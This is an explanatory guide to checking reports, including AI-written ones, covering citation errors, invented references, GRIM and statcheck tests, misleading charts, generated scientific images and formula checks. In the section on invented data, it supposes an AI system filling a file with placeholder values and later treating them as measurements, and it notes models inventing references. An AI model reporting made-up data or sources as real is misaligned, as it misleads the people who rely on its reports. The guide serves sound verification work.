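The best estimate of how often real sources fail to support a claim comes from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 citations with their sources. It found errors in 16.9% of citations and major errors in 8.0%. A major error usually means that the source did not support the claim at all.

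The rate has not improved since the 1980s. It varies so widely that the analysis suggests a new study could find anything from 5% to 46%. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so human authors made almost all of these errors, and AI systems may do better or worse.

Some of these errors are easy to find once the source is open. Liu and colleagues reprint a sentence that reports "32% loss to follow-up" among patients, where the source has 23%. Others require more thought. Several authors justified using three focus groups by citing a study that supposedly recommended this number. The study made no recommendation and had only counted how many groups other researchers used, which ranged from 1 to 96. Its authors later checked 205 articles that cited it and found this kind of misreading in 50.7% of them.

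Language models can help check citations against their sources. Liu and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,453 citations with the relevant passage from each source. The models had to label each citation as correct or as one of nine types of error. The researchers scored each label with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or applies the label wrongly. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 at recognising passages that were irrelevant to the claim, but only 0.28 to 0.53 on claims broader than the source's finding and 0.19 to 0.43 on claims that the source only partly supported.

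Liu and colleagues also report that the models were very good at the simpler decision between correct and incorrect, with average scores of up to 0.97. But they report an F1 of 0.86 or less for the "correct" label. The score for the simpler decision is the average of the scores for its two labels, so even a perfect score on "incorrect" would give no more than (0.86 + 1)/2 = 0.93. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, and it's safer to plan with the lower one.

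Someone also has to obtain the source and find the passage. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tested a program that does both. The program found a free full text for 57.6% of references. It located the relevant evidence 98% of the time when searching an abstract, but 68% when searching a complete paper. If both rates held for the same references, the program would find the right passage in a full text for about 39% of them (0.576 × 0.68).

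Automatic judges also disagree with each other. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), the rate of unsupported citations a study reports depends partly on which judge it uses. The paper recommends first testing the judge against human verdicts, then setting the judge's threshold to catch a chosen share of the unsupported citations.

A person still has to read the source when the full text is behind a paywall, when the claim combines several findings, or when it is unclear how far a result generalizes. Asking the AI system to quote the supporting passage with each citation makes this quicker. The reviewer can search the source for the quote, then read the surrounding text to check whether the passage supports the report's claim.

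Checking for retractions takes little time. *sciwrite-lint* compares each DOI with a database of more than 60,000 entries kept by Retraction Watch, a publication that tracks withdrawn papers. A person then has to decide whether a retraction matters, since an author may cite a withdrawn study to criticise it.

### How many invented references get published

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest of these audits, which covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, from bioRxiv and SSRN (similar sites for biology and social science), and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. The team searched two databases for each title, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair garbled titles, and tried Google Scholar for the rest.

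Real references can fail these searches too. The team therefore measured how many failed before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase since then as invented references. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued until December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they checked a random tenth of the papers.

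*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, describes a program that scanned 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 for individual invented references. The program compared each reference with the record for its identifier, then searched four databases for the ones that didn't match. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the program found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, and that about 91% of its findings were right. It also reports that one paper in 2,828 contained invented references in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

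The audits by Zhao and colleagues and by Topaz and colleagues both show a steep rise in invented references from mid-2024, but their totals differ by a factor of about 27. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references are invented, which is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers because PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025.

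Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology. An invented paper normally has no such identifier, so the audit may have excluded most of the inventions, and it didn't measure how many it missed. Zhao and colleagues, however, attribute the whole increase in unmatched references to language models, so their estimate is too high if anything else has made references harder to match since 2022. Even their estimate for PubMed Central is about a thirtieth of the 8.0% rate of major errors that Baethge and Jergas found in medical citations.

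False references get past the reviewers of conference papers. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 false references in 53 of those papers, or 1.1%. Each paper had at least three reviewers, so these references got through at least 159 reviews. The company has an interest in finding a problem, but it published the full list, so anyone can look the references up.

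The NeurIPS board says it had told reviewers to flag invented references that year, but they may not have looked. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected an invented one. Nobody counted the invented references that reviewers caught in rejected papers, so GPTZero's result is not a miss rate.

Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker on accepted papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML and the computer security conference USENIX Security. They counted works that don't exist and references with largely wrong authors, but ignored wrong years and venues. About one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two references that were likely invented. That is more than four times the share of NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero reported at least one. GPTZero listed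 only references its staff had confirmed by hand and said it had found hundreds more, which may explain part of the difference.

Research papers on language technology also cite works that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the field's main conferences. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one nonexistent work, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

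In the Lancet audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers contained only one or two invented references. A spot check would usually miss them, and running every reference through a checker costs only four cents per paper, so checking them all makes more sense.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 0.2% of references are fabricated, and a checker flags 95% of the fabricated ones and 1% of the genuine ones. Out of 100,000 references, 200 are fabricated, and the checker flags 190 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 genuine references, so only 190 of its 1,188 flags, or 16%, are correct.

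Honest authors have good reason to worry about false alarms. If the errors are independent, a paper with 50 genuine references has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, chance of at least one. Even so, the checker reduces the number of references a person has to look up from 100,000 to 1,188, and it misses only 10 invented references.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many invented references a tool misses. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero told Fortune its tool is more than 99% accurate. If 0.2% of references were invented, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

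The checkers in published tests raise more false alarms than the one in this example. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a simple DOI lookup, twelve language models working from memory, and combined systems, including one that sends a reference to a language model only when a rule-based program can't decide. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to base rates of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, and 0.2%, which is closer to what most of the large audits found.

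| Checker | Inventions caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags that are right at a 2% base rate | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 66% | 16% |
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 5.1% |

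The two-stage system did best, but Kim and colleagues developed its rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit. The language models were less accurate on papers newer than their training data. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

GPT-5.1 caught more invented references when it could search three databases, but it still flagged 48% of genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work only when several databases lack it, and having a person check the less clear cases.

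False alarms can invalidate an audit. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in the 50 survey papers could not be traced to a source. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, İlter withdrew the figure in November. The corrected rate was 0.14% (13 of 9,012 checkable references).

The first audit read the references from PDF files, where spaces were often missing. When the space after a DOI was missing, its program read the DOI and the words that followed as one identifier, failed to find it, and recorded the reference as invented. It also treated fragments of tables as references. None of the 939 references it flagged was invented. It extracted no references from 16 of the papers, including three that together contained nine of the 13 invented references. The second audit read the papers' source files, and recorded a failed search as "not checked" instead of "not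 found".

Many suspicious references are ordinary mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that most of the suspicious references had wrong details or were valid variants. It confirmed that 30 references, in 14 papers, were made up.

### Penalties for invented references

Some conferences reject any paper with a citation confirmed to be invented, whatever the reviewers thought of it, which is known as desk rejection. In 2026, ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after a program flagged their references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. The organisers argued that a citation is a formal claim about another work, that authors have a duty to check every source, and that an invented citation compromises the whole document. The association's executive later decided that the papers must go through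 the normal resubmission process.

ICLR treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics, and reviewers who invent references in a review can have their own papers rejected. In its account of the 2026 conference, ICLR wrote that its reference checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to papers whose titles authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with a flagged reference, and authors could appeal.

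The NeurIPS board took a milder view of GPTZero's findings, telling Fortune that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. NeurIPS does prohibit invented references, and according to Shmatko and colleagues, the rule allows the conference to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether rejection should be automatic. In *machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asked what readers can infer about the rest of a paper from a single invented reference.

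The board's explanation fits some cases well. The reference to "John Doe and Jane Smith" had the title of a real paper, and a language model could easily have filled in the author names. The explanation fits less well when the reference matches no real work, as in 66 of the 100 cases by Ansari's count, because someone who asks a model to format a reference normally has a real paper in mind.

There is also some evidence that papers with invented references tend to have other problems. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 the rate of invented references was 4.5 times higher in these than in accepted papers. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these papers for other reasons. This is a correlation across many papers, so a particular paper with an invented reference may still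 have correct results. But finding one is a good reason to check the rest of the paper more closely, starting with its other citations.

Automatic rejection also requires agreement on what counts as an invented citation. ACL's statement concerns works that don't exist, while ICLR also includes real works with "egregiously incorrect" details. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of checkers changes with the definition. If a real paper with the wrong venue doesn't count as invented, the rule-based program alone does better than the two-stage system.

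## Checking numbers, tables and figures

A wrong number often contradicts another number in the same document, so a reviewer can catch many errors without an outside source. Sums are the easiest to check. Rows should add up to their total, and percentages that cover every case should add up to about 100. A percentage also has to be possible for the size of the group. The heart failure study's figure of 18.1% of 200 patients is not, because it works out to 36.2 people.

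Units need a separate check, because a table can add up correctly and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A 300-watt server that runs all year uses 0.3 × 8,760 = 2,628 kilowatt-hours. If a report lists ten such servers at 2,628 megawatt-hours each, the column total will still be ten times each entry, so a reviewer will find the mistake only by calculating an entry from scratch.

The text, tables and captions should also agree. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested software meant to recognise AI-generated images, using genuine images for comparison. The main text gives 2015 as the publication year of the articles the genuine images came from, but a figure caption gives 2025. The difference matters because an image from 2025 might itself be AI-generated.

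*Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models read charts, contains a similar slip. It gives the number of model responses as 32,000 in the abstract and more than 48,000 in the introduction. The lower figure is the product of ten models, 1,600 charts and two conditions. However, the methods section lists twelve models, while the main results table has ten, including one that the methods section leaves out. A reader can find these discrepancies in a few minutes, but only the researchers can say which entries are wrong.

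### The GRIM test

Some reported means are mathematically impossible. Suppose 28 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a report gives their mean as 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. Rounded to two decimal places, a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers could give 5.19.

This is the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. In general, a mean M printed to D decimal places from N whole numbers is possible only if some whole number S satisfies:

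N(M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) ≤ S < N(M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ)

In the example S would have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46. A related test, GRIMMER, applies the same reasoning to standard deviations.

GRIM works best on small samples. The mean of 28 answers can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a mean with random decimals would fail 72% of the time. With 90 answers it would fail 10% of the time, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean passes.

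When Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the test in 2017, they could check 71 of the 260 recent psychology articles they looked at. Of these 71, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

A failed test can be a false alarm. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, a mean of 5.19 is possible, because 140/27 rounds to 5.19. It is also possible if each person's score is the average of three answers, because the total is then divided by 84, and 436/84 rounds to 5.19. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over this issue. A critic had reported means as impossible in a study of how men respond to women's scent. The researchers replied that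 each score combined two or three ratings, and with the larger divisor some of the means were possible. Correct mean ages can also fail the test, because researchers may record ages in fractions of a year.

A mean can also fail this check because of how it was rounded. The same commentary discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, which reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a whole-number scale. Both narrowly fail. Totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78, but cutting off the third decimal gives the published values. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values, but these two means alone would have been weak evidence.

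### Recomputing p-values with statcheck

A p-value follows from the type of test, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that usually depends on the sample size). Anyone who has those three can therefore recompute it. A free program called statcheck does this for whole articles, in four steps that Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe:

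1. Convert the article to plain text.
2. Search for results written exactly in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05".
3. Recalculate each p-value, assuming a two-sided test.
4. Flag an inconsistency if the printed and recalculated values differ, and a gross inconsistency if only one of them is significant at the .05 level.

Statcheck allows for rounding. In the example above, the t reported as 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, which seems to contradict "p < .05", but 2.05 gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result. If the article mentions one-sided tests anywhere, statcheck also accepts a p-value that would be right for a one-sided test.

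Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It could read 258,105 results, in 16,695 of the articles. Of these, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. The rates per p-value were 9.7% and 1.4%, so articles often contain an error mainly because they report many results. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%), possibly because researchers are less likely to double-check a number they hoped for.

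A flag does not show which number is wrong. If an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, the p-value beside it may be correct.

Critics have argued about statcheck's false alarms since 2016, when *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* addressed complaints that nobody knew the program's error rates. The main difficulty is corrected p-values. Researchers who run five tests may multiply each p-value by five, to allow for the greater chance that one is significant by luck. A p-value of .02 then becomes .10. Statcheck recalculates .02 and flags a gross inconsistency, but it would pass a paper that wrongly left out the correction. Schmidt (2016) concluded that statcheck is valid for only some papers, and that nobody should judge the quality of a paper's statistics by it alone.

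When Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with a manual search of 49 articles, it flagged 56 of the 775 results it read. Eleven of the flags were on p-values that had been corrected for multiple tests. Another eleven were on results printed as "p = .000", which the manual checkers had accepted but statcheck treats as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) reports that such corrections are more common than the program's developers had estimated, but that they do not explain the high rate of inconsistencies.

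The same paper reports that statcheck catches between 85.3% and 100% of errors and passes between 96.0% and 100% of correct results. Yet Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, cites a recalculation by Schmidt in which statcheck caught only 52% of errors. Much of the gap probably depends on whether errors in results that statcheck can't read count as misses. In the manual comparison, statcheck read 67.5% of the results. If it caught 85.3% of the errors in those results, and errors were equally common in the rest, it would catch about 58% of all errors.

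Small changes in reporting style can make statcheck miss a result. Böschen tried 187 short test strings and found that statcheck ignored results with a semicolon in place of the comma, or with an effect size before the p-value. It also mistook other statistics for chi-square tests. Missed results don't appear in the output, so a reviewer should compare the number of results there with the number in the document. In a student thesis, Pleunes used a language model to extract results in other formats and reported 97–99% accuracy.

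Despite its gaps, statcheck seems useful when journals run it before publication. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two journals that adopted it with two similar ones that did not, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the two that adopted it. The journals chose whether to use statcheck, so other policy changes may have contributed. But the check takes almost no effort, and it targets the kind of error that readers in the experiment by Augusteijn and colleagues overlooked, a printed p-value that did not match the test statistic beside it.

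### Going back to the data

All the checks so far compare numbers with each other. To find out whether the numbers match the data, a reviewer needs the data and preferably the code.

With both, the reviewer can rerun the analysis on a fresh copy of the data and compare every result with the report. If the analysis uses random numbers, the code should fix their starting point, or the results will differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the printed numbers, but not that the method is right. The wrong standard error formula in the earlier sign-up example would give the same wrong answer every time.

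People and language models both make mistakes when they copy results into a document by hand. It's safer to have the code write the sentence. For the sign-up example, it could look like this:

```python
import csv
rows = list(csv.DictReader(open("signups.csv")))
new = [r for r in rows if r["form"] == "new"]
done = [r for r in new if r["finished"] == "yes"]
print(f"{len(done)} of {len(new)} visitors ({len(done) / len(new):.0%})")
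```

This prints "124 of 200 visitors (62%)". The count and the percentage come from the same calculation, so nobody can swap two digits in one of them.

Printing the counts also exposes errors that leave the percentage unchanged. Suppose eight rows in the file have "New" with a capital letter, and five of those visitors finished signing up. The third line skips these rows, so the program prints "119 of 192 visitors (62%)". A reviewer who knows there were 200 visitors can see that eight are missing.

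If an AI system wrote the report, the reviewer can ask it to list the data file and the line of code behind each number. The list may be wrong, so it is useful only if the reviewer runs some of those lines.

A figure can be checked in the same way, by redrawing it from its source values and laying the two versions side by side. If the values exist only in a table, the reviewer can measure the image instead. Suppose that the marks for 0 and 50 on the vertical axis are 40 and 340 pixels above the bottom edge, and the top of a bar is at 220. The bar then stands for:

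50 × (220 − 40) / (340 − 40) = 30

A bar for the table's value of 36 should reach 256 pixels, and this one doesn't, so the figure and the table do not match. One pixel is about 0.17 units here, so careless measuring can't explain the gap. On a logarithmic axis, the reviewer has to do the same calculation with the logarithms of the values.

### Invented data that agree with themselves

None of these checks can catch invented data that are internally consistent. A made-up mean and p-value may well fail GRIM or statcheck, but if someone makes up 200 rows of data and analyses them properly, the results will pass both, because every mean, standard deviation and p-value follows from the rows. Rerunning the code and redrawing the figures will also reproduce the reported results. An AI system could produce such a dataset without intending to deceive, for example by filling a file with random placeholder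 values and later treating them as measurements.

Altering real data is just as easy. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article about materials research, describes how Google's Gemini took minutes to write reusable code that manipulates X-ray measurements or smooths battery performance curves. Any results calculated from the altered data would also be consistent with it.

A clean set of checks is therefore not evidence that the data are genuine. In a thesis on tools for detecting data fraud, Crone (2025) noted that earlier studies disagreed about which tools work and had not tested how well the tools separate fraudulent articles from legitimate ones.

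The reviewer has to look at where the data came from. In the sign-up example, the reviewer could check a sample of the 400 visitors against the company's own web server log. For a laboratory result, the reviewer could check the original file from the instrument. These records can be forged too, but they are harder to tamper with when someone other than the report's author holds them. If no such records exist, repeating part of the measurement may be the only way to check the result.

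### Charts that mislead

A chart can match its data exactly and still give the wrong impression. If two bars stand for 50 and 52 and the axis starts at 48, the second bar is twice as tall as the first, although its value is only 4% higher. Reading the axis labels before looking at the bars prevents this mistake.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could be used to check figures automatically. Mahbub and colleagues tested whether misleading designs make these models misread charts. They drew 800 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data twice, once with a misleading design such as a shortened axis, a tilted pie or badly chosen colours. The models answered a question about each chart by choosing from seven ordered options. The researchers measured how many options further from the right answer the models' choices were when the design was misleading.

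Charts with an upside-down axis misled the models by far the most. For eight of the ten models, answers were on average 1.97 to 2.61 options further off, often enough to turn a rise into a fall. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved by only 0.18 and 0.39. The researchers then had a model write out the chart's values and axis settings before a second step answered the question. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all eight designs from an already low 0.099 to 0.024 and helped most of the other models, though generally less.

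Misreadings like these can lead to wrong decisions. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 140 tasks that required reading a chart on a web page and then choosing an option in a form. Each task had two versions, identical except that one used a clean chart and the other a misleading one. Human reviewers had confirmed that the right answer could still be worked out from the misleading chart. Across 13 models, the average success rate was 77.4% with clean charts and 43.2% with misleading ones.

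| Model | Success with clean charts | Success with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best on clean charts but no better than the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on misleading ones, so a model's score on ordinary charts is a poor guide to whether it would notice a misleading one. In 616 of the 689 cases where an agent solved the clean version and failed the misleading one, it chose the option that the misleading design suggested.

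In a test with six models, a general instruction to be careful about misleading charts raised success only from 40.8% to 45.6%. Having the values written out looks more promising, although the two studies used different models and tasks. Neither study tested people on the same charts, so they can't show whether a human reviewer would do better. Until someone measures that, asking for the numbers behind a chart is safer than relying on a person's or a model's reading of the image.

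### Generated scientific images

Some scientific images are themselves the data. In a western blot, for instance, dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains, and there may be no table of values to check the image against.

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts notice when AI has altered an image. They took 52 real images from 16 published studies, all either western blots or photographs of tumours from animal experiments. They had ChatGPT Images 2.0 make a version of each that reversed the apparent result, using instructions as simple as to keep the background and reverse the trend. Each image took five to ten attempts on average, and the researchers discarded the failures.

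Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers, tried to tell real images from altered ones. They flagged 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the real ones, which is no better than flagging at random. Their reported average accuracy was 50.5%, slightly above the 50% these rates would give if every reviewer had judged equal numbers of real and altered images. Either the numbers were unequal or one of the reported percentages is slightly off, but the conclusion is the same.

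The test included only the most convincing forgeries, and the reviewers had no training in spotting them, which made it harder. But a forger would also pick their most convincing attempt. The results agree with a survey of 250 scientists described in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, in which experts correctly told real microscope images from generated ones 40–51% of the time.

Detection software did somewhat better. Luo and colleagues measured three commercial detectors by the chance that an altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a real one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The detectors scored 0.790, 0.733 and 0.485. Gosselin had earlier tested three free detectors on 48 real western blots and 48 that ChatGPT had generated from scratch. The most sensitive, Is It AI?, caught 46 of the generated images but also flagged 22 of the real ones. If one image in 200 were generated,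 only about 1% of the images it flagged would be generated ones.

The detectors were also sensitive to cropping. When Gosselin cropped the same images from four bands to two, Is It AI? missed 20 of the generated images instead of 2, and flagged 4 of the real ones instead of 22. A tool whose results depend so much on cropping can't support an accusation against an author. More recent work on other kinds of scientific figure is no more encouraging, and *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, describes the problem as largely unsolved.

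For someone checking an AI-written report, whether an image shows something that somebody measured often matters more than whether software generated it, because a chart that an AI system drew from real data may be accurate, and people also draw wrong charts. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the original, uncropped images and check the information that cameras store in the file, such as the time of the photograph. They also want reviewers to look for biological impossibilities, such as a protein band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grew faster than tumours can, rather than traces of editing.

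## Checking formulas and written proofs

A reviewer can often tell that a formula is wrong before finding the mistake, because the formula gives an impossible answer for some input. The tests below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but usually not where. A formula that passes them all may still be wrong, since each test misses some kinds of error.

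### Units, limiting cases and numbers

Consider the distance a car travels between braking and stopping. If v is its speed, μ is the grip between tyres and road (a number without units, about 0.7 on dry asphalt) and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s², the distance is:

d = v² / (2μg)

Suppose an AI-written report gives a distance as v / (2μg) instead of v² / (2μg). Dividing metres per second by metres per second squared gives seconds, so the formula can't be right. Comparing units catches lost powers, missing variables and sums of unlike quantities, but not a wrong sign, a wrong constant or a misplaced quantity that has no units. For example, μv² / (2g) comes out in metres but is wrong because μ should be in the denominator.

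A reviewer can catch the error in μv² / (2g) as a formula for a car's stopping distance by checking a limiting case, where a variable takes an extreme value and the answer is obvious. As the road turns to ice, the friction coefficient μ approaches zero and the car should slide further and further, but the distance this formula gives approaches zero.

The same test catches the wrong standard error in the sign-up example, which a units check would miss because every quantity is a pure number. If 399 of the 400 visitors had seen the new form and only one had seen the old form, a comparison of the two would be very uncertain. The printed formula divides by the total of 400 however the visitors are split, so it still gives 0.0246, while the correct formula gives 0.49.

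Checking limiting cases doesn't catch errors that make no difference at the extremes. For example, a car's braking distance is v² / (2μg). Without the 2, the formula still gives zero for a stationary car and a very long distance on ice, as it should. Substituting numbers can catch the error if the reviewer has another way to get the answer. At 20 m/s with μ = 0.7, the car loses 0.7 × 9.8 = 6.86 m/s every second, so it stops in 2.92 seconds. Its average speed is 10 m/s, so it travels 29.2 metres. The correct formula gives the same distance, but the one without the 2 gives 58.3 metres.

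A wrong formula can give the right answer for some numbers. The sum of the first n square numbers is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. Someone who misremembers this as n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 and tries n = 1 gets the right answer, 1. With n = 2, the wrong formula gives 4, although 1 + 4 is 5. Many mistakes don't show up when a variable is zero or one, because raising either number to a higher power doesn't change it, so it's better to give each variable a different, unremarkable value.

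For equations between polynomials, a reviewer can calculate how strong the evidence from a successful trial is. If the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most d, and the reviewer picks each variable at random from N values, the two sides agree with probability at most d/N. With an equation of degree 6 and integers from 1 to 1,000, a wrong equation passes one trial at most 0.6% of the time and two trials at most 0.004% of the time. This bound doesn't apply to inequalities, which can hold almost everywhere and fail in one small region.

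### Signs and indices

A wrong sign doesn't change the units and often doesn't change the size of the answer, but it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a check misses an error 90% of the time, and a report calculates how many independent checks would reduce the chance of them all missing it to 5%. The condition is 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln 0.9 ≤ ln 0.05. Since ln 0.9 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so n must be at least 28.4. A writer who forgets to reverse it concludes that n must be at most 28.4, so a single check would be enough. Substituting n = 1 into the original condition reveals the mistake, because 0.9 is greater than 0.05.

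A reviewer can catch sign errors by reading a derivation once just for the places where signs change, such as subtracted brackets and inequalities multiplied or divided by something negative. Testing only the final formula can miss these errors, because two of them can cancel and leave a correct result. Anyone who reuses a line from between the two errors will still get a wrong answer.

Index errors usually show up in the smallest case, where the reviewer can write out every term. The sum 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ equals (rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(r − 1). If a report has rⁿ in place of rⁿ⁺¹, the formula gives 0 for n = 0, but the sum is 1.

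Sign errors also get into research mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those withdrawals reflect only what somebody found within a day, so three out of 722 can't serve as an error rate for the collection.

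An objection to a proof can also be wrong. Someone reported that another OpenAI proof had a statement the wrong way round, then withdrew the report. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped an overbar, a line above a symbol that often turns it into its opposite. For example, if A is the event that a program halts, Ā is the event that it doesn't. "P(Ā) ≤ 0.05" then means that the program halts with probability at least 95%, but without the bar it means at most 5%.

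Extraction can also flatten exponents, so that 2ⁿ becomes 2n. Faulty PDF text also spoiled İlter's first audit of citations. Before reporting an error, a reviewer should check the formula on the typeset page or in the source file, where the overbar is written as a command. A model grader that receives only extracted text will raise the same false alarms, so it's better to give it the source file.

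### Looking for a counterexample

A single exception refutes a claim about every case. The best places to look for one are cases the writer may have forgotten, such as zero, negative numbers, equal values, empty sets and objects that come in several pieces.

For example, one problem in *QEDBENCH* concerns plane graphs, which are points joined by lines that don't cross. The dual of a plane graph has one point for every region of the original, counting the area outside, and one line for every original line, joining the regions on either side of it. The dual has as many regions as the original has points only if the original is connected, meaning it is in one piece. Two separate triangles have 6 points, 6 lines and 3 regions, so their dual has 3 points and 6 lines. In a connected plane graph, points minus lines plus regions equals 2. The dual is connected, so it has 5 regions instead of 6.

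All five AI models in the benchmark wrote proofs that never used the condition that the graph is connected. A human expert gave each one half marks. One model grader gave a proof with this omission 0.9 out of 1 and praised its structure.

To test a long proof, a reviewer can look, for each assumption in the theorem, for a line that uses it. If there is none, the argument would also prove a stronger theorem without that assumption, and a counterexample to the stronger theorem shows that the proof is broken.

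Failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that a claim is true. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A counterexample also can't refute a claim that something exists. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives a false claim of this type about finite groups, which are sets with a rule for combining two elements. It says that in some group with an odd number of elements, the probability that two random elements give the same result in either order is exactly 1/17. No such group exists, but checking groups one by one would never establish that. When a proof claims that something exists, the reviewer can ask for an example and check its properties directly.

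### Deriving the result again

The most thorough test is to derive the result another way without looking at the first derivation. For example, the stopping distance also follows from energy. The car starts with kinetic energy ½mv², and friction removes μmg of it for every metre travelled. Setting ½mv² equal to μmgd gives d = v² / (2μg) again. The earlier calculation used speeds and times, so the two share few steps and are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

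Both derivations assume that the car brakes fully from the first moment. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes one second to react travels another 20 metres, and comparing the derivations would not reveal this omission. A second derivation also confirms only the conclusion. A true theorem can have an invalid proof, which matters if other people plan to reuse the proof's steps.

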